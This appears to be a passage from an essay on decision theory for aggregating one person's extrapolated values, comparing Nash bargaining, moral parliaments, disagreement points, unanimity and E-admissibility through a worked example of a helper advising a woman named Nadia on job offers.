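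### Dividing money and time

When a choice concerns money or time, the helper can give each delegate a share and let them trade. Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022) calls this internal bargaining. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* models the delegates as owners in a market. Plant and Lloyd later developed a similar theory with Patrick Kaczmarek. It starts from a principle they call Proportionality, under which someone with x per cent credence in a moral theory should use x per cent of her resources as that theory recommends.

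Kaczmarek and colleagues support the principle with the case of Jane, who is giving away her fortune. She has 60 per cent credence in a theory on which a dollar spent on deworming pills for distant children does five times as much good as a dollar spent on local soup kitchens. On the other theory, the ratio is reversed. If d is the percentage she gives to deworming, the expected choiceworthiness is

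0.6 × (100 + 4d) + 0.4 × (500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d,

which is highest when deworming gets everything. Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should instead split the money 60–40. If each theory's delegate owns its share and neither can gain by trading, a 60–40 split is the result.

Lloyd argues that Nash's rule doesn't reliably give this answer. Suppose one delegate is cautious, so that its utility is the square root of the fraction of the money it receives. It considers a certain 36 per cent of the money as good as a 60 per cent chance of all of it, because √0.36 = 0.6. If the alternative to agreement is a lottery with 60–40 odds, Nash's rule gives this delegate only about half the money, although its weight is 0.6. If the delegate instead owns 60 per cent from the start, its caution doesn't reduce its share. Ownership also meets the objection that Nash's rule treats splitting a donation as no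 better than a lottery for the whole sum, since each delegate spends its own share unless they trade.

Trade matters when the delegates would otherwise work against each other. In another example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that creating people is wrong. If f, c and m are the fractions of her savings that go to a fertility charity, a contraception charity and malaria nets, the two theories value her donations at

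10f − 10c + 3m and −10f + 10c + 3m.

If each delegate spends half the money on its favourite charity, the donations cancel out and both theories value the result at 0. If all the money goes to nets instead, both value the result at 3. As in Nadia's vote, each delegate would rather fund its own favourite whatever the other does, so they need a binding contract. Kaczmarek and colleagues use Nash's rule to choose the contract's terms, and under those terms all the money goes to nets.

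Plant points out that such deals depend on the delegates' relative wealth. A delegate with £1,000 may prefer to let a delegate with £1 slightly undo its work rather than make a deal. With Jane's numbers, both delegates prefer the nets to acting separately only if neither has more than 65 per cent of the money.

Lloyd's case for proportional shares needs some adjustment for one person's extrapolations. He says that each delegate should receive its "fair share", but E1 and E2 are not people whom an unfair division could wrong. He also acknowledges that proportional splitting can be a bias. Investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four fifths of their savings into bonds, but those offered one bond fund and four stock funds often put four fifths into stocks. He replies that his intuition about moral theories survives reflection better than this habit does.

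If Nadia's reflection would lead to a single set of values, but the helper doesn't know which, splitting her savings looks rather like the investors' habit. As long as the possible sets of values can be compared on a common scale and returns are constant, the whole sum should go wherever its expected value is highest. If reflection could lead her to either of two sets of values that are equally hers, a proportional split is more attractive, because every pound goes to something that one of them endorses.

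Ownership also gives delegates a stake in what the person learns. Plant imagines someone with 40 per cent credence in one theory and 60 per cent in another, who expects studying ethics to leave her at 50–50. The delegate with the larger share would oppose the study because that delegate would lose resources. Nadia's helper should therefore finish any useful inquiry before handing out the shares.

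### Choices that cannot be divided

Employers have already decided how Nadia can divide her working time. She can take the part-time mix, but not 60 per cent of the research post and 40 per cent of the clinic.

Plant considers a diner who would prefer to eat factory-farmed meat but has 40 per cent credence that doing so is seriously wrong and 60 per cent credence that it is permissible. Splitting the plate 40–60 between salad and meat is a poor compromise, since eating some meat is still seriously wrong on the stricter view. Plant objects that a lottery ignores how much more is at stake on that view. The delegate for the permissive view, which has more credence, could impose its choice, but the other delegate might then refuse to cooperate later. Plant prefers that the diner eat the salad now and that the permissive delegate get something in return on another occasion.

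For a single choice with no others to follow, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest giving each delegate a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the delegate's weight. The winner decides, but before the draw the delegates may make contracts about what they will do if they win. In their example, a flood threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. The rescuer has equal credence in two theories, one that counts all the animals equally and one that counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe.

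| Action | Equal status | Lower status for canaries |
|---|---|---|
| Block the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 |
| Block the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the bricks between the shafts kills every animal. Without a contract, the equal-status delegate would block the canaries' shaft and the other delegate would block the giraffes' shaft, so the tickets are worth 15 to the equal-status delegate and 7.5 to the other. Both gain by agreeing to block neither shaft, which is worth 16 to the equal-status delegate and 8 to the other.

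In Nadia's case, the tickets lead to the same outcome as proportional chances voting if there is no deal. With equal weights, E1 and E2 agree on the mix if it is worth 0.7 and leave the choice between A and C to chance if it is worth 0.4. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave open whether to hold the draw or take the most probable option when no contract settles the choice. They consider someone with 10 per cent credence that she should push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others. One of them finds a 10 per cent chance of pushing him plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

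Money can sometimes make up for a job that cannot be divided. Suppose the mix is poor and Nadia has £20,000 to give away. E1 would fund an archive, which it values at 0.2, and E2 would buy equipment for the clinic, which it values at 1.2. Neither values the other's project, and smaller gifts are worth proportionally less. With equal tickets and half the money each, E1 expects 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 and E2 expects 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. If E2 trades its ticket for E1's half of the money, Nadia takes the research post and gives the full £20,000 to the clinic. E1 then gets 1 and E2 gets 1.2, so both do better and no lottery is needed.

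Lloyd describes a similar trade over a whole career. One of Kathleen's delegates thinks the world most needs climate researchers, and the other thinks it most needs donations to global health. The health delegate sells some of its working hours to the climate delegate. Kathleen then splits her career between climate research and software development, and gives all her money to global health. If climate research were open only to people who worked on it full time, the climate delegate would have to buy all of the health delegate's hours and might not be able to afford them.

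### One parliament under several rules

Newberry and Ord point out that many rival rules can be described as parliaments with different procedures. Following the most credible theory gives the largest party absolute power, and maximizing expected choiceworthiness resembles a vote in which delegates score every option. The *Moral Parliament Tool*, from the research group Rethink Priorities, lets users compare such rules with the same delegates. In one test, the group based the seats loosely on a 2019 survey of effective altruists, people who try to find the most effective ways of doing good. The delegates divided money among nine hypothetical projects in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes.

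| Rule | Where the money goes |
|---|---|
| Most credible theory | preventing catastrophes |
| Expected choiceworthiness | shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked-choice voting | shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | several causes, with little for standard global health projects |
| Each delegate spends its own share | the widest spread |
| Nash bargaining | nearly the same wide spread |

These delegates represent the views of a community, and Rethink Priorities designed the projects to bring out differences between worldviews. The test therefore shows that the choice of rule can matter a great deal, but not how often it would matter for one person.

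The tool also shows that the rules respond differently to errors in the utilities. In a parliament with every worldview equally represented, Rethink Priorities increased the scale of one project, a campaign to raise awareness of threats to humanity, tenfold. Expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining then favoured the campaign, but approval voting did not. Multiplying all of a delegate's utilities by ten doesn't affect the Nash result, but this change made one project more valuable relative to the others. In Nadia's parliament, a much smaller error can change the result. If the delegates have equal weights and the helper measures the mix at 0.49 instead of 0.51 for both, a unanimous vote for the mix becomes a tie between the research post and the clinic.

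## Disagreement points and the pull of the status quo

In Nadia's parliament, the votes determine what each delegate can expect without a deal. Under Nash's rule, the helper has to choose this disagreement point, d, and in most of the bargains worked out so far, d is her present job, S. Changing d can change the bargain even if the options, utilities and weights stay the same.

### Why nothing fixes the disagreement point

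When two firms negotiate a merger, the disagreement point is what remaining separate is worth to each of them if they fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that moral theories bargain only in a metaphorical sense, so there is no obvious fact about what would happen without an agreement. They treat the disagreement point as something to choose, and judge the choice by whether the resulting theory gives satisfactory advice.

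If Nadia's helper does nothing, her offers lapse and she keeps her job (S). The helper still needs a reason to set the disagreement point d at S, because it would not have to do nothing if E1 and E2 failed to agree. It could toss a coin between the research post (A) and the clinic (C), or follow whichever delegate has more weight.

Among separate parties, the usual reason is that nobody will sign a deal worse than walking away. A commenter on Thomas Cederborg's critique of coherent extrapolated volition, *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, makes this point about powerful states, which might use force rather than accept a bad deal. E1 and E2 can't use force or walk away, so this reason doesn't apply to them.

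Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest several candidates for d. One is the result of doing nothing, which for Nadia is (0.3, 0.3). Another is the worst-case point, which for Nadia is (0, 0), although no single job would leave both delegates at 0. A third is the random dictator point, which for Nadia is (p1, p2).

With equal weights, all three points give Nadia the same bargain. It is the part-time mix (B) if the mix is worth 0.7 to each delegate, and a fair toss between A and C if it is worth 0.4. The bargains differ when E1's weight is 0.9:

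| Disagreement point | B worth 0.7 | B worth 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Present job (0.3, 0.3) | 38% A, 62% B | 66% A, 34% C |
| Worst-case point (0, 0) | 67% A, 33% B | 90% A, 10% C |
| Random dictator point (0.9, 0.1) | 84% A, 16% B | 90% A, 10% C |

E2 does best when d is the present job, because the rule then guarantees it at least 0.3, compared with 0.1 under the random dictator point. When the mix is poor, the worst-case and random dictator points give the same lottery. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that this always happens when two delegates want different options and have no others to choose from. The poor mix and the present job don't affect the result here, because both delegates prefer some lottery between A and C to either the mix or the job.

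### Dreaded offers and dangerous delegates

The worst-case point depends on which offers the helper counts. Removing every option that some alternative beats for both delegates deals with hopeless offers, but not with an offer that one delegate loves and the other dreads. Suppose a research station in a war zone offers Nadia a job worth 1.05 to E1 and −5 to E2. Nothing beats it for both, since it is now E1's favourite. The worst-case point falls to (0, −5), and with equal weights the products for the leading options become

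research post: (1 − 0) × (0 + 5) = 5

good mix: (0.7 − 0) × (0.7 + 5) = 3.99.

The bargain changes from the mix to the research post because E2 now has so much to lose from disagreement, even though nobody has changed their opinion of either job and the rule does not choose the war zone. The random dictator point has the same problem, since it falls to (0.525, −2) and the bargain is again the research post. If d is the present job, the new offer changes nothing, which is a real advantage of using the status quo.

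Cederborg describes a further weakness of the random dictator point for groups. Suppose 1 per cent of people want above all to make everyone else suffer, and the suffering would be 100 times as bad for the others as their own best outcome would be good. The others would then concede almost anything to avoid a 1 per cent chance that one of these people decides. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts this as more than sufficient reason not to start negotiations from the random dictator point.

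A person's reflection would seldom lead to a version of her that wants to torment the others, but a delegate can make the outcome without a deal bad for the others even without malice. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that Nadia would adopt a severe creed and want to take a lifelong vow of silence, which E1 rates at −100. If E1 has the remaining 99 per cent of the weight, its expected utility without a deal is −0.01, as it was under the threat to vote for unemployment. This time the helper can't simply remove the vow from the options, because one delegate sincerely ranks it first.

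The remedy has to come earlier, when the helper selects the delegates. Cederborg argues that people should reject any system that adopts preferences about them without giving them meaningful influence over which preferences it adopts. Nadia would have that influence if she set the standard that an extrapolation must meet to get a seat.

### A veto for a contented delegate

Setting d at the present job can keep Nadia there, because any delegate content with that job can veto a move. Even if she leaves, this choice of d can tilt the bargain towards whichever delegate the present job suits better. A rule might also choose the present job simply because it is a good compromise, which is not a bias.

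The veto appears if we add a third extrapolation, E3, that cares most about stability. E3 values the present job at 1, the mix at 0.6, and both the research post and the clinic at 0. The mix is the good version, and E3 has a weight of only 0.001, with E1 and E2 sharing the rest equally. If d is the present job, E3's disagreement utility is 1. Every other job, and any lottery with some chance of one, gives E3 less than that, so Nash's procedure discards them all. Nadia stays where she is, although delegates with 99.9 per cent of the weight prefer the mix.

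When the disagreement point d is the worst case, (0, 0, 0), E3 has almost no effect. The weighted product is about 0.70 for the mix and 0.30 for the present job, so the mix is the bargaining outcome.

E3 can veto every change at any positive weight, even 0.001, and loses its veto only when its weight is exactly 0. This is a serious problem if the weights are credences, because a careful helper can rarely be certain that no version of Nadia would rank her present job first. The more versions it simulates, the more likely it is to find one that does. If each of twenty extrapolations had an independent 5 per cent chance of ranking the present job first, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 64 per cent.

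The unanimity rule gives E3 the same veto without using weights. In either case, the other delegates could win E3's consent only by adding something it values, such as money for a cause it supports, until the whole package was worth at least 1 to E3.

### A tilt towards the delegate the present suits

For the tilt, go back to two delegates with equal weights and the poor mix, and allow lotteries. Suppose Nadia's present job involves a good deal of research, so that it is worth 0.6 to E1 and only 0.1 to E2. If the helper chooses the research post with probability p and the clinic otherwise, the product of gains over the present job is

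(p − 0.6) × (1 − p − 0.1) = (p − 0.6) × (0.9 − p),

which is highest at p = 0.75. The bargain is (0.75, 0.25). With d at (0, 0), it would be (0.5, 0.5).

When the best available outcomes lie on the line between A and C, as they do here, the general result is

u1 = d1 + p1 × (1 − d1 − d2)

u2 = d2 + p2 × (1 − d1 − d2).

Each delegate keeps its disagreement utility, and the weights divide only what is left. Here 0.3 is left, and each delegate gets half. To reach (0.75, 0.25) from a disagreement point of (0, 0), the helper would have to raise E1's weight from 1/2 to 3/4. Using the present job as d has the same effect as that change in weight, but is easier to overlook.

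A good compromise reduces the tilt without removing it. If the mix is worth 0.7 to each delegate, the bargain is a lottery with about a 26 per cent chance of the research post and a 74 per cent chance of the mix. With d = (0, 0), it would be the mix for certain. If the mix is poor and the helper rules out lotteries, one delegate or the other would veto every change. E1 would lose from the mix or the clinic, and E2 would lose from the research post, so Nadia stays in a job that E2 rates at 0.1.

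Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explain that a party with little to gain from agreement has a stronger bargaining position. This is a sound prediction about people who can hold out for better terms, but using it to advise Nadia makes how much each of her developed values counts depend on the job she happens to have. If she had been working at the clinic's front desk, in a job worth 0.1 to E1 and 0.6 to E2, the bargain would have been (0.25, 0.75).

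History matters even more if she already has one of the extreme jobs. Suppose all four jobs, including the good mix, are open to her. If she starts in the research post, d is (1, 0) and E1 would lose from any change, so she stays. If she starts at the clinic, she stays there because E2 would lose from any change. If she starts in the job worth 0.3 to each, she moves to the mix. An attachment she has formed to a job could justify a different answer, but the helper can include that attachment in the job's utilities.

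### The present job as a compromise

The present job may also be the right choice. Suppose it is worth the same amount, s, to each delegate, the mix is worth 0.4, and the delegates have equal weights. The two rows for Nash's rule use the present job as the disagreement point, d.

| Rule | s = 0.3 | s = 0.45 | s = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash's rule, no lotteries | move to B | stay | stay |
| Nash's rule, with lotteries | toss between A and C | toss between A and C | stay |
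| E-admissibility, E1 and E2 only | must leave | must leave | must leave |
| E-admissibility, with averages | must leave | must leave | may stay |
| Dominance, no lotteries | must leave | may stay | may stay |

Moving d to (0, 0) would not change either row for Nash's rule. The present job is equally good for both delegates in these cases, so it gives neither a stronger position, and the rule selects it only when it is the best compromise available.

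If the present job is worth 0.55 to both delegates, it lies above the line between A and C, and both prefer it to a fair coin toss between those options. Among the rules in the table, only E-admissibility restricted to E1 and E2 still forbids staying, because neither delegate ranks the present job first. It would forbid staying even if the job were worth 0.99 to both, so this version of the rule is strongly biased against any status quo that is a good compromise but neither delegate's first choice.

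The verdict at 0.45 depends on whether the helper may use chance. Both delegates rank a fair coin toss above the present job, and the present job above the mix. If dominance also covered lotteries, it would require Nadia to leave. A helper that refuses to toss coins therefore protects the status quo in this case, whatever its view of disagreement points.

### Bewley's inertia assumption

The unanimity rule closely resembles a model of choice under uncertainty. In *Knightian Decision Theory*, Bewley (1986) drops the standard assumption that an agent can rank every pair of options. His agent has a set of probability distributions and prefers one option to another only if its expected utility is higher under every distribution in the set, which leaves many pairs unranked. Bewley also assumes inertia, meaning that the agent gives up the status quo only for an alternative it prefers. Replacing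 the probability distributions with extrapolations gives the unanimity rule.

The Reserve Bank of Australia's discussion paper *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000) gives two reasons to assume inertia. It prevents an agent with unranked options from making a series of inconsistent decisions, and it is cautious, since there is little point in changing position if you can't tell whether you will be better off. The second reason fits Nadia best if her reflection would reach a single conclusion that the helper doesn't know, since only then could a move that E1 alone favours turn out to be a mistake.

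The paper also explains how the agent can escape inertia by mixing gambles. Sometimes neither of two gambles beats the status quo under every distribution, but a mixture of them does. This happens in Nadia's case when her present job is worth 0.45. Neither the research post nor the clinic is better than that job for both extrapolations, but a fair coin toss between them is.

Inertia is also weaker when the agent's range of probabilities is narrower. The corresponding range for Nadia is the set of weighted averages of E1 and E2 that the helper considers. If the helper considers every value of α from 0 to 1, the research post can score as low as 0, so it does not always beat the present job's 0.3. If the helper considers only values from 0.35 to 0.65, the research post and the clinic each score at least 0.35, so both beat the present job under every average. The helper may then leave S for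 either of them. Like E-admissibility, this approach requires a common unit of utility for E1 and E2.

Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2020), in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, study an agent for whom the status quo is even harder to leave. This agent accepts a new option only if its worst case is better than the status quo's best case. Suppose Nadia's present job is worth 0.6 to E1 and 0.1 to E2, and a new version of the mix is worth 0.65 and 0.5. Both extrapolations prefer the mix, but the agent would refuse it because its lowest value, 0.5, is less than the job's highest, 0.6.

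Echenique and colleagues offer the rule as a model of people who know the range of results an option could have but can't compare two options state by state. Nadia's helper doesn't need the rule because it can compare her options extrapolation by extrapolation. It also couldn't apply the rule without a common scale, since the 0.5 comes from E2 and the 0.6 from E1.

A different extension would loosen the veto. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, describe a decision maker with several selves, each of which has its own set of probability distributions and compares options as Bewley's agent does. The decision maker considers x at least as good as y if at least one self does, and strictly prefers x if, in addition, no self considers y at least as good as x.

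Suppose the helper treats E1 and E2 as selves, each with several variants. All the variants of E1 prefer the mix to the present job, but those of E2 are divided. Under plain unanimity, one contented variant of E2 is enough to keep Nadia in her present job. Under Nakamura and Yanagita's rule, E2 as a whole reaches no conclusion and E1 favours the mix, so the decision maker strictly prefers the mix. Nadia may then move, even if Bewley's inertia assumption is added.

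This is a sensible way to stop a stray variant from blocking every change, but it depends on how the helper groups the variants. If the contented one counts as a separate self, it can block every change again. Nakamura and Yanagita's selves also differ only in their beliefs. The definition still makes sense for selves with different values, but their theorems assume a shared utility function.

### Yudkowsky's "yes" and "no"

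Yudkowsky thinks that as a person's extrapolated wishes become more spread out, more muddled or more distant from their present outlook, those wishes should lose force as reasons to act faster than as reasons to prevent action. He imagines an 80 per cent chance that our far-future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

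Yudkowsky requires more agreement for steering towards one narrow outcome than for ruling one out, because steering excludes almost every other outcome, whereas ruling one out leaves almost all the others possible.

He was writing about the joint volition of humankind, where an action that only some people want is imposed on the rest. Following E2 doesn't impose anything on E1. But the argument about closing off possibilities also applies to one person, and so does the worry that a distant extrapolation may be mistaken. That worry applies less to E1 and E2 than to the lovers of cheesecake, because Nadia would recognize herself in both extrapolations.

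Listening carefully for "no" doesn't always favour the status quo. If the helper forbids each delegate's lowest-ranked option, E1 rules out the clinic and E2 rules out the research post. The mix and the present job remain. When the present job is worth 0.3, both delegates prefer even the poor mix to it, so the compromise takes Nadia out of her job. A delegate could also say "no" to another ten years in that job. Yudkowsky's rule protects the status quo only if the helper treats staying as something it does not choose.

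Yudkowsky backed away from the rule in the same essay. He decided it might belong in a world people would like to live in, but not necessarily in the first version of the system used to find out what they want. In that first version, the rule could create "inertial mud" or demand an unrealistic degree of agreement before anyone could improve the rules. A requirement to compromise is very hard to abolish if abolishing it also requires a compromise. E3 would pose this problem for Nadia's helper if changing the disagreement point needed every delegate's consent.

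He also asks whether people in the past should have a veto over the future. Many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, including changes we now regard as moral progress. The same may be true within a single life. Nadia at twenty might have recoiled from the job in which E3 is now so content, so it is hard to see why this moment should be the baseline.

### Irreversible mistakes and the cost of staying

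The best case for favouring the present job is that some mistakes can't be undone. Suppose Nadia's reflection will end in E1 or E2, with equal probability, and that the research post and the clinic are both very hard to leave. If she waits until she has finished thinking, there is a probability r that similar offers will return, and she can then take the right one. If they don't return, she keeps a job worth 0.3. To whichever extrapolation she ends with, waiting is worth

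(r × 1) + ((1 − r) × 0.3) = 0.3 + 0.7r,

ignoring the time she spends waiting. That is more than the coin toss's 0.5 if r is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent. It is more than the good mix's 0.7 if r is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent.

This is a reason to give the present job a higher utility, not to use it as the disagreement point. With r at 0.5, the job is worth 0.65 to each delegate, and Nash's rule ranks it above the toss whichever of the three candidates the helper uses for d. But in Nadia's case r is close to 0, because her offers will lapse. And if both end points are equally hers, waiting has no such benefit.

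People who stick with what they have may also be responding to evidence. Gilboa and Wang (2018), in *Rational Status Quo*, model a decision maker who considers several theories, including the theory that her current choice is the best one. She stays put as long as that theory explains her past cases better than any single rival. This could justify inertia in someone whose experience supports her present job, but it gives Nadia's helper no reason to keep her in hers, since both her extrapolations prefer the mix. Even in a case more favourable to the status quo, the theory supporting it can beat each rival and still be less probable than all the rivals together.

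Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status quo bias in decision making*, report experiments in which people chose the status quo disproportionately often, and they found a substantial bias in the health and retirement plans that university staff selected. A helper's feeling that the present job is the safe choice might come from the same bias. Extrapolation should correct this bias in Nadia, so it makes little sense to reintroduce it through the choice of d.

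Inaction also has drawbacks. Yudkowsky says that if the programmers of his system switch it off in time, humanity will be "no worse off than before". If Nadia's helper did nothing when the good mix was available, she would also be no worse off than before, but each extrapolation would get 0.4 less than the mix would have given it. A commenter on Arbital's article makes a similar point by imagining that he becomes dictator of the world. He expects people to have justified objections whether he redistributes everything equally or leaves everything as it is.

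Arbital's examples of ordinary helpfulness support the same conclusion. In one, two people want juice and you can bring only one kind. If there is no kind they both like, Arbital suggests finding one that one of them likes and the other doesn't mind, and using something like a coin toss to decide whose preference to satisfy. It doesn't suggest bringing nothing. Arbital also counts refusing to deal with someone whose preferences are incoherent among the less helpful responses. That fits awkwardly with its advice to leave alone whatever the extrapolations disagree about.

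Staying can harm other people as well as Nadia. Suppose her employer is about to transfer her to another city, away from a father who depends on her. She could avoid the move by taking any of the three offers, since the research post is remote. E1 still values the present job at 0.3, but E2 now values it at −0.5. Let the mix be poor and the weights equal, and keep d at the present job. Before the news of the transfer, the bargain gave the clinic a 50 per cent chance. Now it is

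u1 = 0.3 + (0.5 × 1.2) = 0.9

u2 = −0.5 + (0.5 × 1.2) = 0.1,

so the clinic's chance falls to 10 per cent. E2 is the delegate that cares about the father, and it loses influence because doing nothing would hurt him. The worse inaction becomes for him, the less the bargain gives to E2.

The worst-case point avoids this result if the helper first removes the present job, which both delegates now like less than the mix. The disagreement point is then (0, 0), and the clinic keeps its 50 per cent chance. The worst-case point is therefore a better default than the status quo for one person's extrapolations, as long as the helper checks for dreaded offers like the one from the war zone. It can check by recalculating the bargain without each unselected offer in turn. If the result changes without an offer, the helper should exclude that offer when it sets d.

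## How many options each rule permits

Changing the disagreement point d can change the bargain, but whatever d is, no other option is better for both delegates than the bargain. Suppose x is the bargain, and both E1 and E2 prefer another option y. Since x gives each delegate at least its disagreement utility, y does too, so the helper would not have discarded y. Both delegates gain more from y than from x, so the product of their gains is larger for y, and x cannot be the bargain. The dominance rule therefore always permits the Nash bargain, with or without lotteries.

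The unanimity rule may not permit the bargain. If the disagreement point d is Nadia's present job and some option is better for both delegates, the bargain is also better for both, so unanimity permits it. This is not guaranteed for other disagreement points. If the good mix is on offer, E1 has a weight of 0.9 and d is the worst-case point, the bargain is a lottery with a 67 per cent chance of the research post and a 33 per cent chance of the mix. This lottery is worth about 0.23 to E2, less than the 0.3 E2 gets from the present job, so unanimity does not permit it.

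### The bargain as a weighted sum

Whether the bargain is E-admissible depends on whether lotteries are available. Suppose they are, and both delegates gain from the bargain x. For any other option y, consider a lottery that gives y with a small probability t and x otherwise. It changes each delegate's utility from ui(x) to ui(x) + t × (ui(y) − ui(x)). If t is small enough, both utilities stay above d, so the helper can compare this lottery with x even if it would have discarded y as a sure outcome.

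The bargain maximizes p1 log(u1 − d1) + p2 log(u2 − d2). As t rises from 0, this sum changes at the rate

p1 × (u1(y) − u1(x)) / (u1(x) − d1) + p2 × (u2(y) − u2(x)) / (u2(x) − d2).

The rate cannot be positive, because a small chance of y would then improve on the bargain. This is the first-order condition for a maximum. If we write wi for pi / (ui(x) − di) and rearrange, we get

w1 u1(x) + w2 u2(x) ≥ w1 u1(y) + w2 u2(y).

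Since y could be any option or lottery, x maximizes w1u1 + w2u2. Dividing this sum by w1 + w2 gives a weighted average of u1 and u2, where the weight on u1 is α = w1 / (w1 + w2). The bargain is therefore E-admissible if every weighted average of u1 and u2 counts as permissible.

For example, let E1's weight be 0.9 and d the present job. With the good mix on offer, the bargain is the lottery of 38 per cent A and 62 per cent B. E1 gains about 0.514 and E2 about 0.133, so

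w1 = 0.9 / 0.514 = 1.75, w2 = 0.1 / 0.133 = 0.75, α = 1.75 / 2.5 = 0.7.

At α = 0.7, the research post and the mix both score 0.7, the clinic and the present job score 0.3, and no lottery scores more than 0.7. E1 has 90 per cent of the weight but a coefficient of only 0.7, because it already gains far more than E2. If the helper had set α to 0.9, it would have chosen the research post outright. The bargain would not have been E-admissible if the helper had allowed only values of α from 0.45 to 0.55.

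The coefficients adjust to the delegates' units. Multiplying E1's utilities by 10 also multiplies its gain by 10, which divides w1 by 10 and leaves w1 u1 unchanged. But the helper must know the bargain before it can calculate the coefficients, so it cannot use the weighted sum to find the bargain.

Treutlein notes that when lotteries are available, every undominated point maximizes some weighted sum, not just bargains, and that the coefficients are unique wherever the boundary of the available utilities is smooth. The good mix is at a corner of that boundary, so any α from 0.3 to 0.7 selects it. If some delegate gains nothing from the bargain, the formula for wi divides by zero, but the bargain is still E-admissible by the equivalence of dominance and E-admissibility.

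### Two ways to fail E-admissibility

The bargain can fail if only u1 and u2 count as permissible. When the weights are equal and the good mix is available, the bargain is the mix, but E1 ranks the research post first and E2 ranks the clinic first.

The restricted version of E-admissibility forbids the mix, which is worth 0.7 to both extrapolations, and permits two jobs that are each worth 0 to one of them. This counts against the rule. If Nadia's reflection is equally likely to end in E1 or E2, and their scales are comparable, the mix has an expected value of 0.7 and each permitted job has an expected value of 0.5. If both end points are equally hers, each permitted job has the lowest possible value for one of them.

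Counting the averages avoids the problem. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, suggests interpreting each utility function in his set as a pattern of choice that a person who cannot rank all her options might follow. On this reading, an average of u1 and u2 describes a way Nadia might choose while she is still torn, whether or not her reflection could end there.

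The other failure remains even when all the averages count. If the mix is poor, lotteries are unavailable and d is the present job, the bargain is the mix, but no average ranks the mix first. The derivation does not apply because the helper cannot add a small chance of another job to the mix. The bargain is still the mix when d is the worst-case point, because the mix then has a product of 0.16 and the two extremes have products of 0.

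In research on optimization with several objectives, an undominated point is called "supported" if some weighted sum selects it and "unsupported" if none does (*ParetoChat*, 2026). The poor mix is unsupported. When options cannot be blended, most of the undominated ones may be unsupported, according to *A simple and efficient dichotomic search algorithm for multi-objective mixed integer linear programs* (2019). If Nadia had hundreds of job packages instead of three offers, E-admissibility might exclude most of the options that dominance permits, possibly including the bargain.

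If the helper could toss a coin but left that possibility out of its calculation, the bargain is at fault, because both delegates prefer a fair toss between A and C to the poor mix. Evren also supports a stricter test than dominance here. The test forbids choosing an option if the person prefers an even lottery between two others to it, even when that lottery is not available.

The case is harder if Nadia has good reason to refuse any use of chance. The helper must then serve one extrapolation well or both poorly. Suppose her reflection would reach a single unknown end point, the two candidates are equally likely, and their utility scales are comparable. Either extreme then has a higher expected value than the mix, so the fault still lies with the bargain. If both end points are equally hers, the helper may reasonably care more about a gain to whichever extrapolation is doing worse. Nash's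 product allows for this, but a weighted average trades one extrapolation's utility for the other's at a constant rate, so here the failure counts against E-admissibility.

A different objection to E-admissibility applies equally to the bargain. Bales, Cohen and Handfield argue in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that an action is permissible if, however the world turns out, its result is no worse than that of any alternative. They use this principle against Caspar Hare's prospectism, a close relative of E-admissibility that permits an action only if some way of completing the agent's preferences gives that action the highest expected utility.

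To adapt their main example to Nadia, suppose a coin toss decides which of two sealed envelopes holds the research contract and which holds the clinic contract. The right-hand envelope also contains a bonus worth 0.05 to each extrapolation. Wherever the contracts are, E1 and E2 disagree about which envelope is better, so the principle of Bales and colleagues permits the helper to take the left-hand one. But before anyone opens them, the right-hand envelope is worth 0.55 to each extrapolation and the left-hand one 0.5, so E-admissibility, dominance and Nash's rule all require the helper to take the right-hand one. Since both extrapolations would want the helper to do that, the objection has little force in Nadia's case.

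### Adding an extrapolation

Adding an extrapolation can remove options from those that unanimity permits as alternatives to the present job, but it can't add any, because the new extrapolation can veto departures from the status quo. Under dominance, an excluded option can become permitted if the new extrapolation prefers it to the alternative that was better for all the others. Under E-admissibility, an option that was best for some permissible function is still best for that function. Apart from ties, the sets of undominated and E-admissible options can therefore only grow. If two research posts are equally good for E1 and E2, a third extrapolation may prefer one of them, and Walley's version of dominance would then exclude the other.

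The table shows what happens if the mix is poor and the helper adds the extrapolation E3. E3 values the present job at 1, the mix at 0.6, and the research post and the clinic at 0. The delegates have equal weights, and d is the worst-case point. Only the bargain may be a lottery.

| Rule | E1 and E2 | E1, E2 and E3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | B | S |
| Dominance | A, B, C | A, B, C, S |
| E-admissibility, extrapolations only | A, C | A, C, S |
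| E-admissibility, with averages | A, C | A, B, C, S |
| Nash bargain | 50% A, 50% C | 67% B, 33% S |

The poor mix becomes E-admissible even though E3 does not rank it first. With coefficients of 0.41 for E1 and E2 and 0.18 for E3, the mix scores 0.436, the present job 0.426, and the research post and the clinic 0.41 each. The bargain is still a single lottery, but it no longer includes either of its original prizes.

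When the extrapolations are many and varied, the permissive rules may exclude almost no options, and unanimity may allow no change. Bargaining still gives the helper an answer, but the helper must set the weights again each time a delegate is added.

Adding an exact copy of E1 does not affect unanimity, dominance or E-admissibility, but it can change the bargain unless the helper divides E1's weight between the copies. *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games* (2009) cites a result by Ehud Kalai that any bargain with unequal weights is equivalent to one among more players with equal weights. For instance, giving E1 a weight of 2/3 has the same effect as having two copies of E1 bargain with one E2, all weighted equally.

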